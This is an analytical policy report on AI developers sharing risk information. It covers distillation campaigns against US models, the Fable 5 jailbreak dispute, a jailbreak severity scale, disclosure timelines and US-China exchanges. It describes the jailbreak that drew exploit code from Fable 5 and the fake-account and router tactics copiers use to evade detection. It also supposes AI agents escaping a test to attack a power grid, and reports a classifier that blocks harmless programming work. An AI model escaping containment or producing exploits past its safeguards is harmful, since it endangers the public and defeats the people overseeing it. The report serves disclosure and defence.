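In 2026 American developers began to use their shared channel against Chinese companies that they accuse of copying their models. They call the practice adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, obtained at scale and against that company's terms. It harms every American developer, so competitors should find it easier to discuss than most dangers.

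### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Toner said people also largely accept distillation by researchers who aren't building a commercial competitor.

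A developer can copy a model without stealing its parameters. It opens an account, sends the model questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can also have the original model write practice tasks or grade the new model's attempts. Answers that include the original model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, which is one reason developers often show users only a summary of that reasoning.

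The safety concern is that the student model learns the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) warned Congress that a foreign state could use the copied abilities in cyberattacks on the United States, and that if the developer releases the student openly, any criminal could use it too.

### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how copiers get access anyway, through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

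A single account used for copying may look ordinary. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The pattern is visible only across accounts, when hundreds of them send variations of the same prompt.

Copiers also spread their requests across several American companies and the cloud services that resell their models. If one route closes, their software switches to another. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its own systems, but not those sent to Gemini or GPT. A cloud service may also know a customer's identity when the model's developer doesn't.

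### What the companies disclosed

Google and OpenAI both warned about attempts to copy their models on February 12, 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google said it had detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese company.

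In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to avoid detection, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways around its restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said those employees had written code to collect AI models' answers automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

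Anthropic gave the most detailed description on February 23. It counted more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 false accounts and attributed them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What led Anthropic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Data attached to the requests, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
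| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. In some of the three cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which makes the attribution more convincing than one company's records alone would.

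The Alibaba figure came in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for all four companies at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP warns that these counts are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody outside the company has verified them. They also cover only the requests to Claude that Anthropic detected.

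### From private exchange to an official advisory

By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. In a White House memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying. He also planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, ASIS International reported.

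The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed with a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8 that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

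The agencies listed the models the companies had allegedly copied but did not show the records behind the list, and some details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt.

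These mistakes suggest careless drafting but don't undermine the central accusation, which matches what Anthropic and OpenAI reported. However, the agencies may have relied partly on those companies, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, compare activity across developers, cloud services and resellers, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers so the answers are less useful for training.

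### China's response

The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, and that the ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

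In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had given no evidence. They also cited the Commerce Ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

The complaint about evidence is fair when applied to the public advisory. The argument that distillation is a neutral technique is weaker, because the Americans object mainly to false accounts and broken terms of service, and the agencies themselves accepted that distillation is legitimate in general. An American company can train on a Chinese open-weight model, within its licence, without using a false account. China would have a stronger case if one of the accused companies published its training data or explained the accounts that Anthropic traced to its staff.

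### How a second opinion reduces false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to copiers. The company's test flags 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

- Copiers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Innocent accounts flagged: 0.001 × 999,000 = 999

Although the test is very accurate, half of the flagged accounts are innocent because there are 999 innocent accounts for every copier. If the company followed the agencies' advice and altered its answers to flagged accounts, about 1,000 honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

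Now suppose that all these users also have accounts at a second company with an equally good test, and that the companies act only when both flag the same user.

- Copiers flagged twice: 0.99 × 0.99 × 1,000 = about 980
- Innocent users flagged twice: 0.001 × 0.001 × 999,000 = about 1

The companies miss 10 copiers but spare 998 innocent users. This result assumes that the companies can match the same user across their systems and that their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails or if the companies choose a different rule.

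| Rule and assumptions | Copiers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's test | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Both must flag, perfect matching, independent errors | 980 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Both must flag, but a tenth of false alarms occur at both | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Both must flag, but they can match only 40% of users | 392 | Fewer than 1 | 99.9% |
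| Either may flag, independent errors | 1,000 | 1,997 | 33% |

The two tests' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A university team comparing chatbots, or a group of safety researchers, may send thousands of similar prompts to both companies, and both tests could mistake it for a copier. The third row shows that pooling still helps a lot, but the companies should let flagged users appeal.

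Matching accounts across companies is probably the harder problem. A copier can use a different name and email address at each company, so comparing customer lists would miss it, even with private methods that reveal only the names that match. Payment details, network addresses and the wording of prompts are harder to change across thousands of accounts. Banning an account that serves both copiers and ordinary customers also punishes the ordinary customers.

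The rule also works badly with a weak test. If each company catches only 60% of copiers, requiring two flags reduces that to 36%. The companies would do better to combine their evidence before deciding, for example by comparing the prompts that suspicious accounts send. They could require two flags for an automatic ban and have a person review any account with only one.

A developer can copy American models by buying records of conversations that other people have had with them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct copying. The people in those conversations may be ordinary customers asking ordinary questions, in which case their activity would not look like copying even if American developers pooled their information.

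### What a shared opponent does to incentives

Sharing threat data about copiers is attractive under the decision rule. The benefit, b, is high because a warning helps the sender find more of the same campaign. The commercial cost, c, is low because a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about the sender's next model. A leak would tell the copiers which accounts to abandon, but they find that out anyway when a company bans the accounts.

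Developers also have a reason to act together. If Anthropic blocks a copier whose software then switches to GPT, part of the problem moves to OpenAI. The copier still has a strong model to learn from and competes with Anthropic.

Even with such good reasons to cooperate, the companies were slow to do so. At a House hearing on June 4, two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole said that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered among many companies and that antitrust concerns had kept the forum from discussing countermeasures (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In the written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export law, especially on distillation.

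Meserole's statement is compatible with Bloomberg's report, which described companies sharing information to detect copiers, not planning together to stop them. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts carries little antitrust risk. But if all the companies agreed to demand the same identity documents or hide their models' reasoning, they would jointly make their products less useful to ordinary buyers as well as to copiers.

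People disagree about how much caution antitrust law requires. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Each company can also act alone. Google has defences that make its models' answers less useful for training a student model, and Anthropic is developing similar ones. Antitrust fears can explain the lack of a joint plan, but they don't prevent a company from protecting its own model. A law such as S. 5105 would make a joint plan legally safer.

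The forum's membership is another limit. The agencies listed Grok among the copied models, but its maker, SpaceXAI, was not a member in June. The independent resellers that copiers use to hide their identity were not members either. Without them, the forum will miss part of the evidence even if its members share everything.

The exchange on distillation is good evidence that competitors can share threat data, but it would be a mistake to expect the same cooperation on other dangers. Reports of copying are complaints about an outsider, while a developer that reports a failed safeguard has to admit its own fault to competitors who may use it to win customers. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that developers will share embarrassing findings.

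### Whether copying cut the American lead

Meserole told the hearing that the American lead had fallen from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that an elaborate system for distilling American models had developed over the same period. Meserole thought the two were related, but did not say that distillation caused the whole change. The 4–6 month figure is within the range of current estimates.

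There is good evidence that distillation helped. A company wouldn't redirect half its requests to a new Claude model within a day unless it expected to benefit. Copying can also save a developer a lot of money and time, because the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write the same examples.

The timing supports the claim less well. SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimating the values by eye from a chart. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or just after the earliest date the agencies gave for the campaigns, and the gap then grew while copying was under way. Earlier copying may have gone undetected, and a gap in index points is not the same as a lead in months. Still, one would not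 expect this pattern if distillation were the main cause of the narrowing.

The volumes don't settle the question either. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to the other companies, although R1 narrowed the gap more than any other Chinese model. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny share. They could still matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a much smaller set of examples.

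SCSP accepts that Chinese developers made real engineering gains and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of copying. The scores may also exaggerate how far China has caught up. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that copied models don't reproduce all the originals' abilities. A model trained on another model's answers can do well on the kinds of question those answers covered and worse on unfamiliar tasks.

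Distillation probably shortened the US lead, but by how much is unknown. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese developers have the material to do that.

### Safety warnings and commercial interests

American companies sell expensive access to closed models and are losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. Chan reported that Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States. A warning that such models are dangerous copies may protect the public, but it also helps the companies that issue it.

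Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the companies use security to shut out competition. In July, much of the AI industry signed an open letter organised by Nvidia against restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence had attracted attention, but Anthropic did not. Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

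Anthropic's February post gives the suspicion some support. In it, the company argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already favored. Google called distillation intellectual property theft, a label that Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described as "somewhat loaded". Many writers and artists would agree, since AI companies trained their models on other people's work without permission.

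The accusations can still be true and worth investigating when the accuser has a commercial motive, but the motive affects which parts of a warning deserve the most trust. A competitor or cloud service can check network addresses and payment details against its own records, but it can't check claims that distillation explains China's progress or that a particular export rule is the remedy.

Missing safeguards are a separate problem from distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards, but a developer can add safeguards to a distilled model or leave them out of one it built itself. The public is in danger if anyone can download a model that is good at hacking and easy to misuse, whoever first developed its abilities. If a company warns only about models that compete with its own, or proposes restricting cheap models without testing whether they are dangerous, commercial interest is a better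 explanation than safety.

A developer can make its warnings more credible by keeping the evidence separate from its policy proposals. It should give the dates its counts cover, explain how it identified the company it accuses of copying, and estimate how many accounts it flagged wrongly. It could also let an outside auditor examine a sample of the records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could confirm that the accounts belonged to the accused company without publishing details that would help the company avoid detection.

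## Handling a flaw that a competitor has found: the Fable 5 case

American developers find it harder to cooperate when the problem is in one of their own models. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within days, the US government restricted the model so severely that Anthropic shut it off for everyone. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it was an unusual competitor because it also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

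### From release to shutdown and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

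Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

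The two sides describe Friday, June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived between 5 and 5:30 p.m., used the export powers described earlier to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut the models off for everyone. President Trump had approved the administration's decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

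Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted all the restrictions on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days without it.

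### Whether Anthropic heard first

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but give no date. Amazon was testing a model released on June 9, so Anthropic could have had at most about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to officials.

Anthropic may also have had few details. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes Anthropic as saying that only "verbal evidence" supported the claim of a jailbreak. Soon afterwards, Anthropic had the written report, which it showed to an outside expert. Most likely, Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before telling the government, but Anthropic had to respond to the ultimatum before it could study the evidence properly.

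It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details.

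### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is correct, the directive withheld help that foreigners could already get from a Chinese company.

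Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme to reward people who report flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other models on the market were not a comparable threat because they were below the level of Mythos. This argument has merit, because a gap in safeguards is more worrying when the model behind them is more capable. Anthropic's tests show that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was ordinary, but they don't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

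Anthropic says that the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos. The company was judging its own product, but it reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right about the flaw's severity.

Officials reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently provide these, so if any jailbreak were enough to take a model off the market, every model would have to be withdrawn. CNAS points out that Britain's AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, and that Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's documentation.

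### Suspicions about motive

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" the previous October. Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former member of the administration, could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. He said the government had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei refused.

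Amazon's finding looks more like the trigger for the directive than its only cause, because officials also had security concerns that had little to do with Amazon. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the additions damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

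The government may have had another reason to hurry. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. If officials did suspect this, they should have told Anthropic at once, because Anthropic had the usage records and could have looked for the group.

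### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

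- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available. The top score is 4, for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
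- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published one gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the flaw soon, but cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

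### Scoring Amazon's finding

All the scores in this table are judgements based on the published accounts, not official ratings.

| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker and competing models did the same work | 0 |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, but an exploit for only one | Low, but above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompts resembled a defender's ordinary questions, but most of the output was not an attack | Medium |
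| Discoverability | Amazon apparently kept the prompts private, but others could probably think of similar ones | Medium to high |

The result is CJS-0, because a capability gain of 0 ends the calculation. The other three scores would matter only if officials were right and the technique also gave access to abilities no other model had. In that case, the capability gain might be 3 or 4, and the finding could rank near the top of the scale.

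The whole dispute therefore depended on how other models compared on the same task, which Anthropic, Amazon or CAISI could have tested. Ninety minutes is too short for that test, but a day or two might have been enough.

The draft also has a gap in how it scores discoverability. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique that consists of fairly ordinary questions can meet both descriptions. The higher score is safer, because other people could ask the same questions even if Amazon kept the technique confidential.

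A bigger weakness is that capability gain depends on what competitors have released. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores 0 because every scanner can detect it. That makes sense for an old flaw, but if a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is good at hacking, serious jailbreaks of American models could also drop to CJS-0 even though the public would be in more danger. Assessors should therefore record which models they used for comparison, and should not remove a safeguard just because a score falls.

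### What became of the scale

The industry has taken up the idea but has not settled on a standard. On November 10, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the forum, so the proposal is probably based on their draft. It has a better chance of wide use than the draft because OpenAI and Meta are also members.

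CNAS would rather have the government score jailbreaks. It proposed a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from several companies and decide how to respond. One of its four criteria, missing from Anthropic's draft, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also when a model carries out a long task by itself. This criterion is useful because a real cyberattack takes many steps.

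### What Anthropic promised the government

When the restrictions ended, Anthropic announced four commitments:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own staff will work with the testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order created.
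- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments are voluntary, and some continue work Anthropic was already doing. The promise to notify officials sets no deadline and does not define a "significant" jailbreak, although the severity scale could supply a definition. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to resolve the dispute. Bove notes that it was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its main product.

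### Whom to tell first, and how long to wait

A company that finds a flaw in a competitor's model should normally tell the competitor first, because only the competitor can fix it. The finder should send the exact prompts and the model's answers in writing to a named person, and ask for confirmation. Amazon and Anthropic could have used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which covers jailbreaks, but it is unknown whether they did.

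Outside researchers often have no such contact. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) and say that SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws.

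Developers now decide for themselves how quickly to fix a jailbreak. An AI developer rarely needs the 90 days that software suppliers often get, because it runs the model on its own computers and doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update. The following times would be reasonable.

| Finding | Time for the owner | When to tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| Widely available models can do the same | Two to four weeks to fix it | In a routine summary |
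| A new dangerous ability, with the technique still private | 24 hours to confirm it and a few days to block it | When the owner confirms it, or after 24 hours without a useful reply |
| Someone is already using it to do harm, or lives are in danger | None | At once, and the owner at the same time |

Amazon's finding belongs in the first row on the evidence Anthropic published, but in the third if officials were right about Chinese use. Even then, the owner needs to hear the details as soon as the government does.

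How a company tells officials matters too. Jassy raised a technical finding by phone with senior officials who don't test models themselves. Jassy was concerned about all the leading models, but the directive applied to only one company. A better report would be a page or two from the researchers to CAISI, with a copy to the model's owner. It would describe what the model did, whether other models can do the same, and how the owner has responded.

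The owner has obligations too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic could have blocked the reported prompts while it argued about their severity. A temporary block gives both sides time to run the comparison, and the owner can impose one without admitting that the flaw is serious.

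### How a penalty affects the next report

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. The earlier decision rule shows how little it takes. Let r be the chance that a report leads to a shutdown and P the cost of the shutdown to the company. The company gains by reporting when

b > c + q × L + r × P

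In the earlier starting point, the benefit b was 10 and the other costs were 8. If a shutdown would cost 100, silence is the better choice once the chance of a shutdown exceeds 2%.

In this case, the penalty fell on the company with the flaw, not on the one that reported it. A company can now hope to get a competitor's product off the market by reporting a jailbreak. Amazon probably didn't have this motive, given its investment in the developer and its own lost sales of Fable 5, but the next company to report a flaw may have no such stake. Officials can reduce the incentive by testing every reported technique on the reporting company's own models before they act.

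A developer might also stop inviting outsiders to test its models, or argue that every jailbreak they find is minor. So far there is little sign that developers have generally stopped reporting risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the government about their encryption findings later in the year, though those weaknesses were in other people's systems, not in the companies' own models.

The directive also affected US allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. French politicians treated the shutdown as proof that Europe needs AI that the United States can't switch off. Governments that trust American suppliers less may also be less willing to share their own findings with them.

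### The case that the pressure worked

Defenders of the directive can point to improvements. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access and begun work on a severity scale, which the industry had lacked. It also opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

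The reporting programme is the best evidence that outside pressure had an effect. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, which faced no such crisis, is still closed and restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure rather than a difference in danger.

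It is less clear that the pressure made Fable 5 safer. In July FAR.AI, the safety organisation Gleave leads, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, while those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. However, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before release, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well without a shutdown.

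Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days. If Moussouris is right that Amazon's prompts were ordinary defensive work, the classifier mainly hinders defenders. Both defenders and attackers can switch to a competing model.

The government could probably have obtained most of these improvements with less force. It could have given Anthropic a few days to block the prompts, had CAISI compare the results with other models, and issued the directive only if those steps failed. A threat may have been necessary, since Anthropic at first refused to act, but the 19-day shutdown mostly added to the harm.

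## Exchanging risk information with Chinese developers and officials

Everyone in the Fable 5 dispute was subject to the same government, but two rival governments are involved if a US developer finds a danger that a Chinese company ought to know about. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work. The United States faced a similar choice over whether to help rivals keep their nuclear weapons safe.

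### Why a developer might warn a rival

An accident in China can harm Americans. AI agents that escaped from a test at a Chinese company could attack computers in any country. Thieves who stole an unreleased Chinese model that was highly skilled at hacking could use it against American hospitals.

A warning can also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt message explaining the accident would give them a reason to wait, especially if it included evidence they could check.

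The developer also has a commercial reason to share risk information. A serious AI accident in China could lead American voters to demand limits on American models, much as Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990, although none used the Soviet design.

Rivals sometimes cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US and China agreeing to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

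### Why it hesitates

Warning a Chinese developer about a risk may give a competitor useful information or reveal how the American developer tests its models. Export law may also forbid it. Z.ai, for example, has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since January 2025, so an American company needs a licence to send it almost any unpublished technology.

A Chinese company may not be able to keep the warning to itself either. Since September 2021, China has required suppliers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry passes these reports to bodies that include China's main civilian intelligence service. An American who privately tells a Chinese supplier about an unpatched flaw should therefore assume Chinese intelligence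 will learn of it within days.

In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer discovered Log4Shell, the flaw in widely used software mentioned earlier, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Some Chinese engineers are willing to warn foreigners, but their employers now have a reason to tell the state first.

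### Nuclear locks and the rivals who got them

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. American engineers developed these locks around 1960. The US government had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases in which the United States did and did not help other nuclear states with safety and security technology.

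| Recipient | Period | What was at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The idea and basic design of the locks | The US shared them, partly through a Pentagon official's public speech |
| Russia | 1990s | Security for warheads and nuclear material | The US shared equipment and expertise through years of joint work |
| China | 1990s | More advanced locks | The US considered helping but did not |
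| Pakistan | After 2001 | More advanced locks | The US withheld the locks but gave other help, such as training and detection equipment |

In Ding's explanation, both the complexity of the technology and trust between scientists matter. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked. Later ones were built deep into the weapon, so American engineers could not help anyone install them without discussing the weapon's design. That kind of help takes long, close contact, and each side has to trust the other not to use that contact for spying.

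American and Russian weapons scientists built some of this trust before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites for the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country measured the other's nuclear explosions. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange only in the mid-1990s, and it ended within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. Pakistan had little such contact, and its officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

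The comparison is useful but covers only four cases, which differ in other ways too. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an open enemy. Treaty obligations made it harder to help Pakistan with its weapons. No one knows how many accidents the shared technology prevented.

For AI, the comparison suggests that a US developer can share a simple idea with a rival fairly easily, but complicated help requires relationships that take years to build. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson about early contact between experts. It also suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to pursue technical cooperation.

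### Nuclear cooperation with China

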